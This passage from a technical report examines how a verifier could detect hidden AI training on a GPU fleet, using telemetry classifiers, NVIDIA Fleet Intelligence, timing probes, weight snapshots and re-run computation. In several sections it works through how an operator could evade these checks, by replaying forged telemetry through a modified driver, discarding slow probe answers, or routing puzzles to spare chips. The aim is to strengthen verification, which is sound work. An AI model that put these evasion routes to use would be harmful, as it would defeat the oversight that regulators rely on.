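| Question | Is the chip training? | Does the served model match its claimed size? |
| Added running time | None that the researchers could measure | 1,200–5,300% |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 87–93% |

The figures for Wave's overhead and accuracy come from Rahman and Tajdari, who note that the two accuracies aren't comparable because the tasks differ. At 1,200% overhead, a job takes 13 times as long, and at 5,300% it takes 54 times as long. No operator could run a fleet that way for 90 days, but a verifier might use the method to check a short task occasionally. The method would not work on an H100 in full confidential mode, which disables the performance counters.

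The nine general readings are therefore the practical option for monitoring a whole fleet over a reporting period. They add little enough overhead that a verifier can collect them continuously. The next problem is then the number of false alarms.

### How many flags would be correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 62% of runs were training, and 97.4% of the flags were correct. Training would be much rarer on a fleet that mainly serves customers. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that inference accounts for over 90% of computation for language models, and *TokenPowerBench* (2025) finds that inference dominates energy use in large deployments.

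Suppose that 1% of windows are training, and take 100,000 windows:

- 1,000 show training, and the classifier flags 989 of them.
- 99,000 show something else, and the classifier flags 3.06% of them, or 3,029.

Only 989 of the 4,018 flags are correct, which is about one in four. The general formula, with p for the share of windows that are training, is

share of correct flags = 0.989p / (0.989p + 0.0306(1 − p)).

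| Share of windows that are training | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 97% |

If the example fleet ran only inference, it would produce about 47 million separate 30-second windows a day, and 1.4 million of them would be false alarms, too many for a verifier to investigate individually.

A verifier could make the classifier stricter by requiring a higher probability before it flags a window. If 1% of windows are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, with no loss of recall, for 90% of flags to be correct. In practice, a stricter setting would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that each user choose their own setting, but they report error rates for only one.

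A verifier can also look at the total share of flagged windows without investigating any of them. At the published error rates, the classifier would flag 3.1% of windows from a fleet running only inference. If 3,200 of the 16,384 chips were training, the share would rise to about 22%. Even if the operator disguised the training in a way that the classifier catches only 43% of the time, the share would be about 11%, more than three times the inference-only level.

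This comparison requires the verifier to know how often the operator's honest work triggers false alarms. If the declared inference service resembled training enough to trigger them 11% of the time, an honest fleet would look the same as the one with the disguised run. The verifier could measure the rate by running the same service, with realistic customer traffic, on machines it controls.

### Combining windows and chips

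A verifier looking for a training run that takes weeks has no need to judge each half-minute separately. Suppose it flags a chip only if at least two out of three windows look like training. If errors in the three windows were independent, the false-positive rate would be

3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³ ≈ 0.28%.

Recall would rise to 99.96%. If 1% of cases were training, 79% of flags would be correct instead of 25%. Combining all 120 separate windows in an hour would remove nearly all errors.

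But errors in adjacent windows aren't independent. With a new window every 15 seconds, adjacent windows share half their readings. Even windows that don't overlap usually come from the same program on the same chip. If an inference service resembles training in one window because of how it groups requests, it will probably still resemble training a minute later.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the errors. If every pair of n windows has the same correlation, the windows are worth only

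n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when the verifier averages their results. With ρ = 0.1, the 120 windows of an hour are worth about nine. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about two, and adding more hours hardly helps.

Rahman and Tajdari don't report this correlation, but their results for different window lengths give some indication of it. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for all lengths from 15 seconds to two minutes. If errors in the 24 five-second windows that make up two minutes had been independent, combining those windows should have brought accuracy close to 100%. The comparison is indirect, because the classifier calculates new features for a longer window instead of taking a vote among shorter ones, but it suggests that many errors last for at least two minutes.

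In the worst case, the classifier is always right about some programs and always wrong about others. The 3.06% would then correspond to about 16 of the 537 runs that did no training, and watching those runs for longer would never correct the mistakes. However, this case would also produce fewer alarms to investigate. Among 1,000 long jobs of which ten are training, the verifier would flag about 40 and find nearly all ten. A regulator with inspectors may find that workload acceptable, even though three out of four inspections would find no training.

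Combining measurements over time helps most with short-lived errors, such as those that occur while a server loads a new model or waits for requests. The average run in the study lasted less than three minutes, so the data can't show how much this would help over a day or a month.

A verifier can also combine telemetry from the chips working on one job to see whether hundreds of them slow down at the same moment. Patel and colleagues observed such slowdowns across whole training clusters, and a classifier that examines each chip separately can't detect them. Counting the chips that appear to be training is less useful, because the classifier tends to make the same errors on chips running the same program.

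The verifier also has to know which chips belong to the job, and it shouldn't classify the job by what most of them are doing. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, about 2,460 of the 3,200 chips only generated text, so that rule would label the whole job as inference.

### Does training necessarily use more energy?

Training takes about 6N operations per token and inference about 2N, where N is the number of model parameters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore conclude that training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much energy as running inference on them. They argue that someone hiding a training run can move this energy use around or train less, but can't eliminate it through disguise.

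The argument compares equal numbers of tokens, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. If each operation uses energy e, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND × e. Serving three times as many tokens takes 2N × 3D × e, which is the same amount. A chip that draws 600 watts for an hour uses 0.6 kWh whether it is training or serving. The verifier could apply the ratio only if it also knew how many tokens the chip had processed, and the operator would normally supply that figure.

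The ratio of three is also a ratio of operations, and the ratio of energy can be different. At the utilisation assumed for the example fleet, an H100 can train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 950 tokens a second. Serving the model at two bytes per parameter takes 140 GB of memory, so the operator needs two H100s. If the two chips handle one request at a time, they have to read all 140 GB from memory for each new token. Their combined memory bandwidth is about 6.7 TB a second, so they generate at most 48 tokens a second, or 24 per chip. Each generated token then takes about 40 times as much chip time as a token in training. Generation draws less power than training, but not 40 times less, so inference uses more energy per token in this case. Operators avoid this waste by handling many requests together, which reduces the energy per token of inference relative to training.

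Power readings alone don't distinguish training from inference either. *Minos* (2026) shows an AMD accelerator repeatedly exceeding its rated power while running inference with an 8-billion-parameter language model. By contrast, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports that H100 servers peaked 18% below their rated power during training. The servers' power and energy use also changed significantly with the number of training examples in each batch.

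Partly because of this difficulty, Rahman and Tajdari recommend a two-stage classifier for actual use. The first stage uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI at all. The second separates training from inference by patterns over time. It ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so an evader can't defeat it just by matching a typical power level. They also added total energy as a feature, but over a fixed-length window that is just average power multiplied by time.

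The argument is stronger when it is about how much a disguise slows training. The backward passes take up chip time whatever an evader does, and any other work added as a disguise takes up more. Rahman and Tajdari consider this too expensive for the largest models, although they leave for future research how much performance is lost to disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. The slowdown might not deter the operator in the example, whose whole fleet could complete a run at the EU threshold in just under 18 days. Even if a disguise made training five times slower, the run would still finish within the 90-day period.

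### Workloads outside the tests

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test ordinary inference at scale, where servers answer many users at once. This is the most important gap for an operator that declares it runs only inference. The false-positive rate of 3.06% comes from simpler inference runs and non-AI work, so the rate for a busy commercial service could be higher or lower.

The researchers also tested only single servers, with no more than eight GPUs. A large training run uses thousands of chips in many servers, connected by a different kind of network. They expect such training to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible given the power swings in Azure's clusters. Nobody has measured the classifier's detection rate at that scale.

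The listed workloads don't include reinforcement learning, and because the categories add up to all 867 training runs, it probably wasn't left off the list by mistake. A chip that alternates between generating text and updating parameters, as can happen in reinforcement learning, might look like it is training in one window and running inference in the next. The published error rates don't cover that case.

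The disguises all used PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The researchers did not test custom low-level GPU programs, which an operator with skilled engineers could write. They also did not test accelerators from other manufacturers, such as Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips.

A cloud company may not be able to collect the same readings. Patel and colleagues explain that a tenant's virtual machine usually controls the GPU and the driver that supplies fast readings. On the servers they studied, the company's own connection to each GPU provided a reading every five seconds at best. A 30-second window would contain about six readings instead of 30, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test their classifier with readings that far apart.

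## Whether the telemetry itself can be trusted

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, an evader could change the training program but not the readings. An operator that controls the servers can also change the readings, for example by sending the verifier invented power and memory figures. The classifier's result would then be based on those figures, and its 98.2% accuracy would not apply to what the chip did. The verifier therefore needs to know how each reading got from the chip to the verifier's records.

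### NVIDIA's monitoring service

The main system that already sends GPU readings to someone other than the operator is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA first presented it as an optional service to help data centres stay within their energy budgets, avoid overheating and catch failing parts early. General release followed in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). NVIDIA describes how it works:

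1. The customer installs an agent, a small monitoring program, on each server that contains GPUs.
2. The agent collects readings on the host computer, the GPUs, the NVLink connections and the network, and streams them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs.
3. The service compares the readings with earlier ones, raises alerts, and shows the customer a dashboard of utilisation, power, temperature and errors.
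4. Once a day, or on demand, the agent obtains signed measurements from each GPU and forwards them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.

The agent's source code is public, so anyone can see what it collects. It can't change a server's settings.

The attestation in step 4 works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Fleet Intelligence collects readings but doesn't attest the chip. For the example fleet of 16,384 H100s, the service would therefore supply telemetry without an integrity check. An H100 can still produce a signed report, but a verifier would have to request it by other means.

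On newer chips, the operator can anticipate the daily check because the agent runs on the operator's own server. A verifier would do better to trigger the on-demand checks itself, at random times.

### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). It described the service as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

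Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described an earlier, narrower rule that required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest data centres then under construction would house hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so that figure could be lower than the number at one such site.

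Several details that would determine the value of the audits are still unknown:

- Infobae reported that NVIDIA had not disclosed when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers, or what happens to companies that refuse.
- TecnoAndroid adds that NVIDIA had not explained how the audits would check location.
- TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published enforcement procedures or penalties.

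TechRadar describes the service as a way for NVIDIA to verify identities and locations, but NVIDIA describes the customer as doing the verifying. If the customer produces the evidence and the Bureau inspects it, the audit's reliability depends on how easily the customer could falsify that evidence.

The announcement came the day before NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees in private, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. On 3 December he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and said no company could stop smuggling alone.

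Jensen Huang conceded at a hearing that smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China, the Los Angeles Times reported in *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). He said it was "difficult", if not "impossible", to tell exactly where the chips end up, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026).

Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possible smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang testified that NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the company blocked some inspections of shipments, and that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling. A ban on future sales can punish a customer that refuses an inspection, but it doesn't reveal what happened to the chips the customer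 already has. NVIDIA would face the same problem if a neocloud switched off the agent.

### What the audits ask and what the service collects

An export audit and a check on the example operator's declaration need different facts.

| Fact | Does Fleet Intelligence supply it? | Export audit | "Inference only" declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity of each chip | Yes, with a signed check on newer chips | Needed | Needed, to count the chips |
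| Location | Yes, by an undisclosed method | Needed | Secondary |
| Utilisation, power, temperature | Yes | Not needed | Useful if authentic |
| Program or job | Not among the data NVIDIA describes | Not needed for identity and location | Needed |

A chip can pass an audit of its identity and location while being used for work that another rule forbids. An auditor would find the chip where its owner said it was, even if a developer in another country were using it remotely. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely training models on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

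Location evidence also depends on who replies to the location check. Tom's Hardware reported NVIDIA had developed software to estimate a GPU's location from telemetry and network delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request came from at most 1,000 km away. The operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

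The operator could leave a small computer in the permitted country to answer the verifier on behalf of chips in another country. To rule this out, the verifier would need the chip itself to sign a fresh nonce in less time than the computer would need to forward the nonce abroad and return the signature. A daily attestation without a tight deadline wouldn't suffice, because the computer would have time to forward the request.

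### From the sensor to the verifier

On a newer chip, Fleet Intelligence supplies both telemetry and attestation, and it is tempting to treat the telemetry as attested. But the signature covers only the chip's firmware and configuration. The readings take a separate route:

| Stage | Who controls it | Does GPU attestation cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors and firmware on the GPU | NVIDIA, through signed firmware | Firmware only, at the time of the check |
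| Driver in the host's operating system | Operator | No |
| Monitoring library and agent | Operator | No |
| Network connection out of the data centre | Operator | No |
| NVIDIA's cloud service | NVIDIA | No |

An operator could falsify telemetry between the GPU and the dashboard without altering the GPU. For example, it could record a day of readings from chips that serve customers, then change the driver on 400 other servers to return those readings while their 3,200 GPUs train a model. Each GPU would still pass its daily attestation check because its firmware is genuine, and the dashboard would show ordinary inference.

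Publishing the agent's source code doesn't prevent this. Inspectors can confirm that the published agent accurately reports what it receives, but the operator can run a modified copy, or run the original on top of a modified driver. The developer-forum user who loaded an altered driver and still passed attestation showed that the GPU's signature doesn't expose a modified driver.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in the H100. The chip keeps no sealed log of its use, and anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

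This design is reasonable for the service's original purpose. A data centre that wants to find overheating chips has no motive to falsify its own data, which NVIDIA calls "customer managed and customizable". The design becomes a problem only when someone else relies on the data as evidence against the customer.

Because the agent streams readings out of the data centre as it collects them, the operator can't rewrite March's figures in May, once it knows what the auditor is looking for. To cheat, the operator would have to falsify the readings from the start and keep them consistent with everything else the auditor might check. To benefit from this, the auditor should get the readings from NVIDIA's copy, not from a report the operator downloads and hands over, and NVIDIA would have to keep the original readings for the whole reporting period.

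### What authentic readings would require

To satisfy Rahman and Tajdari's assumption that the operator can't tamper with the telemetry, a system would need three protections.

Trusted firmware on the GPU, or another component that the operator can't alter, has to read the counters and sensors directly. If the figures pass through the host's driver before they are signed, the signature only protects them from changes made after the driver reported them.

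A nonce shows that a single answer is recent, but telemetry is a continuous stream, so it needs another protection against replay. The chip could number and time-stamp its readings and chain their hashes, as a confidential virtual machine's measurement registers do for software. If the chip signs the latest hash once a minute, the operator can't remove, reorder or repeat a reading without breaking the chain. The operator can still cut the connection, so the verifier needs a rule for handling gaps, as it does for unanswered attestation requests.

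The volume of data is manageable, but keeping the signing key and the sensor readings out of the operator's reach is much harder. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 16,384 chips add up to about 4.6 terabytes over 90 days, before the numbering and signatures. If each chip signs once a minute, the whole fleet produces about 2.1 billion signatures over the same period.

The verifier has to know that an approved monitoring program collects and signs the readings, and that the program did not change between checks. Running it inside a confidential virtual machine could meet part of this requirement, if the measured image also included the driver and blocked all other administrator access. But full confidential mode on the H100 restricts activity readings, so NVIDIA would have to decide which ones the chip could release without exposing the customer's work.

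If a system lacks signed messages, an attested agent or protection against driver modification, the operator can easily get round the other two protections. Signed messages from an unattested agent can contain invented figures, and an attested agent can forward figures that a modified driver has already changed.

A 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, gives some reason to think such a system is feasible. They propose that hardware could produce trustworthy measurements of a workload's size and operating hours, and list network cards and switches among the possible places to measure. They expect that some mechanisms could work through firmware or driver updates that use existing features such as secure boot.

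They also describe large open problems besides tampering. The hardware must not leak the chip owner's data, and it has to work across different chip designs and network layouts. Cost, disruption to operations and long lead times matter too, since a change to a chip's design can take years to reach data centres. ("Years" is a cautious reading of the normal pace of chip development, not a figure from the workshop.)

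A firmware update that signed a few activity readings would probably stop a tenant or an ordinary company from editing them, but an operator backed by a state could attack the chip itself. Monfared and colleagues doubt that protected execution can withstand such attackers, and point to repeated attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions. These include TEE.fail, a 2025 attack they call low-cost, which breaks the protection by intercepting traffic between a processor and its memory.

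### Probes that trust neither the host nor the chip

Monfared and colleagues propose a way to check GPU utilisation without relying on figures the operator could falsify. The verifier sends the GPU a task it can finish on time only if enough of its computing capacity or memory is free, then times the response.

The researchers consider settings where the verifier trusts the host, the confidential mode, or neither the host nor the GPU. They focus on the last, where both may run modified software. They designed four kinds of probe.

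#### Hash puzzles

The verifier sends the GPU a random value and asks for an input whose hash is below a target number. No shortcut is known, so the GPU has to try inputs until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p attempts on average. The puzzle uses Argon2, a hash function that takes up a set amount of memory for every attempt, here 1 MB per thread. This makes solving the puzzle less efficient on chips without fast memory.

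With an average solving time of m, the chance that the GPU still has no answer after time t is

e^(−t/m).

A program that takes half of the GPU's hashing capacity doubles the average time the GPU needs to solve a puzzle. But a single slow answer is weak evidence that such a program is running, since about 37% of puzzles take longer than average even on an otherwise idle GPU.

#### Sequential delay functions

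Here the GPU squares a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a large fixed number:

x → x² → x⁴ → x⁸ → …

Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. The GPU also returns a proof that lets the verifier check the result without repeating all the steps. Since a single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 chains at once, some with about a million squarings each. Solving times varied much less than those of hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

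#### Matrix multiplication

Most of the operations in an AI model are matrix multiplication, and recent GPUs have circuits for this, called tensor cores. Hash puzzles and squarings run on the GPU's general-purpose cores, so to load the tensor cores, the researchers built puzzles from products of two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices. One product takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10^13, operations, which an H100 could perform in about 0.07 seconds at its rounded peak speed.

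The verifier needs a cheap way to check the answer. For matrices A and B and a claimed product C, it can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

The test takes about 1/11,000 of the work of the full multiplication. In the standard version, a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, so it passes all five rounds that Monfared and colleagues used with probability at most 1/32. In practice, the verifier also has to allow for small rounding differences.

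#### Memory residency

For this probe, the verifier first loads a large block of random data into the GPU's memory. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends nonces and asks for a hash that depends on them and on scattered parts of the block. The GPU can read its own memory quickly. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower link, which adds a delay of about

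amount of data fetched ÷ speed of the link.

The random data can't be compressed, and the fresh nonces prevent the operator from preparing answers in advance.

### When the verifier accepts

For the probes that run continuously, Monfared and colleagues give this procedure:

1. The verifier sends fresh puzzles at regular intervals and starts a timer each time.
2. The GPU solves them and returns one hash that combines all the answers.
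3. The verifier checks the hash and subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from the measured time.
4. After a set number of rounds, the verifier averages the times of all valid answers. It accepts if the average is no more than 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second.

If the verifier requires one round every two seconds, λ is 0.5 and the average must not exceed two seconds. An average below the limit suggests that the chip had enough capacity for the puzzles.

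Hash puzzles need many rounds because their solving times vary widely. The standard deviation equals the average, so the standard error after n rounds is 1/√n of the average. To distinguish an idle chip from one that other work has slowed by 20%, a verifier can set a threshold halfway between their average solving times. Keeping that threshold at least two standard errors from both averages requires about 580 rounds, which takes about 20 minutes at roughly two seconds per round.

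An operator could also cheat the procedure, because the average includes only valid answers and the decision doesn't depend on how many rounds failed. The operator could use half of a chip for other work, which would double the average time to solve a hash puzzle, and send a wrong answer whenever a puzzle took longer than the new average. It would fail 37% of the rounds, but the valid answers would take about 84% as long, on average, as on an idle chip, so the verifier would accept. The verifier can prevent this by counting each failed or missing round as a very slow one.

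### What the experiments measured

Monfared and colleagues tested the hash puzzles and delay functions on the T4, an older and much smaller NVIDIA GPU, and the other probes on the H100. They ran each probe alone and then alongside language models of different sizes.

| Probe | Part of the GPU it loads | Effect of a language model on the same GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash puzzle | General-purpose cores and memory | Slower answers, more so with a 7-billion-parameter model than with a 1.1-billion one |
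| Delay function | General-purpose cores | Slower answers, depending on which cores the model used |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | Slower answers, more so with larger models |
| Memory residency | Memory | Slower answers once the model displaced part of the data |

The memory probe gave the clearest result. The researchers placed 60 GB of random data either in the H100's own memory or in the host's, and took 550 measurements. Response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter model that didn't fit in the remaining memory, part of the data moved to the host and the delay appeared. They could also tell the two cases apart when they sent the challenge over a network.

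They then compared how much power and memory each probe used, and how much it slowed a language model, over ten minutes of continuous use. The three computing probes raised power consumption, took up memory and noticeably slowed the model. The memory probe used almost no extra power and barely slowed the model because it ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it occupied 60 GB of memory the whole time.

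Monfared and colleagues describe the probes as heuristic indicators of use, "not as proofs". They do not claim that the probes fully resist an adversary, and they report no false-positive or false-negative rates because they set no formal thresholds. The measured distributions are far enough apart that the memory probe looks promising on one H100 in a known setting. A verifier of 16,384 chips would still have to learn how often power limits, network congestion or faulty hardware caused similar delays on chips whose operators were complying.

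The timing of the memory probe is a smaller concern. After each challenge, the verifier picks a random wait between zero and 120 seconds, with every length equally likely. The next challenge is therefore least likely to be imminent right after the previous one, and an operator could move the data out for ten seconds at that point and then put it back. Each attempt would carry a 1-in-12 risk of being caught, so the chance of escaping 50 times in a row, over about 50 minutes, is only 1.3%. The researchers see no practical advantage in other random schedules, and for a run that lasts weeks the choice of schedule is unimportant.

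### The memory that remains

While an 80 GB H100 holds the verifier's data, it has 20 GB left for honest inference. The operator would then need at least seven H100s to serve a 70-billion-parameter model that otherwise fits on two, even without setting aside memory for conversations.

Monfared and colleagues argue that the probe also deters hidden work, because an operator who keeps the data in place has less memory for its model and loses speed. That argument is strongest for a single GPU. In a large training run, developers divide the parameters and the optimiser's data among many chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.6 TB for these, or 0.5 GB on each of 3,200 chips. Temporary data takes more, but the operator could reduce it by using smaller batches or recalculating some values. Training in the remaining 20 GB would be slower but probably still possible.

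A verifier could fill nearly all the memory to prevent this, but then the chip couldn't serve customers either. The probe is therefore better suited to chips that the operator declares idle.

### Which chip answered

A correct answer doesn't identify the chip that produced it. An operator could send the puzzles to a spare GPU while the chip under test continues training. Monfared and colleagues make this harder with tasks that run poorly on ordinary processors. They also propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between GPU models. It can reveal that an answer came from a different type of GPU, but it can't distinguish one H100 from another. They accept this limitation because they only want to tie the work to a class of hardware.

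A verifier of a large fleet has to account for spare chips that answer puzzles on behalf of chips doing hidden training. If the verifier sends each chip a one-second puzzle once a minute, at staggered times, one spare H100 could answer for as many as 60 chips. An operator could hide training on 3,200 chips with about 54 spares. If the verifier sends different puzzles to all the chips at the same moment, the operator needs nearly as many spares as hidden training chips.

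In the memory probe, a spare chip can stand in for only one declared chip, even if the challenges aren't simultaneous, because each declared chip holds a different 60 GB block and a spare has only 80 GB of memory. An operator with thousands of undeclared H100s could still pass the probe, but it could also train on those chips directly.

The verifier could combine a probe with a signature from the chip's attestation key. This would link the result to a particular device if trusted firmware both ran the probe and signed the result. But the verifier would again depend on NVIDIA and the chip's security, which the probes were meant to avoid.

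Another option, software-based attestation, uses a time limit instead of the chip's secret key. The GPU runs a program that calculates a checksum of its own code and a fresh random value. The designers tune the program so closely to the hardware that any instructions added to conceal a change would delay the answer. Monfared and colleagues cite SAGE, a GPU method of this type by Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, among protocols that could help record measurements when the host has a protected environment but the GPU is untrusted. They caution that the GPU would remain opaque in that setting. A timed checksum can help show that the intended probe ran unaltered, but the verifier would need further evidence of what ran before and after it.

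### Free or busy, but with what?

A fast answer suggests that the tested capacity was free, while a slow one suggests that other work was using it but doesn't identify that work. All the competing programs in the experiments were language models running inference, so the tests show that inference slows the probes, but not whether training slows them in a recognisable way.

Differences between probe results could hint at what a chip is doing. A chip that is slow at matrix multiplication but quick at sequential squaring is probably using its tensor cores heavily. But the same pattern could come from a backward pass, a customer's long prompt, or forward passes that generate synthetic data.

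This matters for the example operator, which declares that its whole fleet serves customers. Chips serving customers and chips in the hidden training run would both be busy and answer slowly, so the verifier would have no reason to treat the training chips' slow answers as a violation.

The probes would be more useful if the operator declared that 3,200 chips were switched on but idle. The verifier could then send puzzles to all of them at once, or fill their memory and check it at random times. Slow answers would contradict the declaration, whatever other work the chips were doing. Continuous puzzles would use a lot of power, so a verifier would probably prefer the memory probe or occasional puzzles.

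Monfared and colleagues also suggest uses that don't require the verifier to identify the work, such as detecting covert GPU sharing. A tenant who has paid for a whole H100 could run a probe while its own programs are paused. If the answers come back slowly, the tenant has reason to ask the cloud company who else is using the chip.

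## Workload receipts, re-run computation and compute accounting

A probe can show that a chip is busy but not what it is doing. To find that out, a verifier can have the operator state what each chip did, in a form the operator can't change later, and check some of the statements by re-running the computation. Each statement, called a workload receipt, is a signed job manifest that also names the model and includes hashes of the inputs and outputs. The hashes commit the operator to particular data without revealing it.

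### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, laid out an early design of this kind for enforcing rules on large training runs:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware freezes the chip briefly and copies the model parameters in its memory to the operator's storage. Developers divide a large model among many chips, so each copy contains only part of the model.
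2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every model it trains, the operator keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings (including the random seed) and a series of checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions of the model.
4. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
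5. For each hash, the operator has to supply a transcript that leads to the copied parameters.

Training changes the parameters at every step, so even some of a model's parameters are nearly unique to the run up to that moment. Because snapshots are taken at random times, the operator can't swap in harmless parameters just before one. Shavit wanted physical inspections because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in security, but usually leaves visible damage.

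Shavit suggested that snapshots could cover inference too. A chip used for inference as declared would hold the same declared model in snapshots taken weeks apart. The chips in the example fleet's hidden run would instead hold parameters that match no declared model.

The inspector needs to examine surprisingly few chips. Let q be the share of chips in the hidden run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T the length of the run in days. For a single inspection at the end, Shavit's formula for the number of chips s that gives a detection probability p reduces to

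s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))).

The exponential term is the chance that a chip took no snapshot during the run. If a 90-day run uses 3,200 of 16,384 chips, and each chip takes snapshots at a rate of one every ten days, an inspector who examines 11 chips has a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit also estimated the effort for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

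Shavit presented this as a high-level design with unsolved parts. The firmware has to locate a program's parameters in memory, and has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. Until somebody solves that problem, the verifier would have to exempt some chips.

### Re-running parts of a training run

A transcript is useful only if the verifier can tell a real one from a forgery, and repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore drew on proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier checkpoint of each pair, trains on the recorded data, and compares its result W′ with the later checkpoint W. It accepts if the distance between them is small:

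‖W − W′‖ < ε.

The allowance ε is there because two honest runs on real hardware drift apart slightly.

Other researchers then showed how to forge transcripts that pass the original test. Shavit noted that this line of work relied on rules of thumb and had no proof of security. Verifying an operator is also harder than the problem Jia and colleagues addressed. They assumed a forger who had only the finished model and the unordered training data, but an operator hiding a run also has the true transcript and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training itself.

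Shavit's remedies restrict what the operator can choose afterwards. The firmware could log a hash of the training data and settings before the run starts, when nobody knows yet what the snapshots will contain. The operator could also be required to generate every model's starting parameters from a short seed with a known random-number generator. It then couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones, because the later parts would start from trained parameters.

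Choi and colleagues added tests in 2023 under the name proof-of-training-data. According to Baker and colleagues, these include a random order for the training data, which stops a forger from arranging the data to reach a chosen result, and a check that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it. Some tests take so little computation that the verifier can apply them to every segment. This helps against a forger who joins records of separate runs, because re-running a few random segments would probably miss the join.

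Baker and colleagues note that researchers have tested these methods only in limited experiments. A random data order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data as it trains. An operator could also submit "training" code that overwrites the parameters with finished values hidden in the data. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier require separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and run each in isolation.

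Few operators would hand over transcripts openly. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The operator loads its data there, the verifier runs its tests, and only the result leaves. The same arrangement could protect customers' prompts when the verifier checks inference.

### Re-running inference

The operator in the example declares no training, so the verifier mainly needs to check its inference. The obvious method is to run the declared model on a prompt from a receipt and compare its answer with the recorded one. Honest operators often fail this test because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. An inference server groups requests differently from moment to moment,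 which changes the order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 copies of one prompt, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues (2025), compares numbers inside the model instead of the final text. The provider records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and sends a compact encoding of them with the answer. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and checks that its values are close enough to the provider's.

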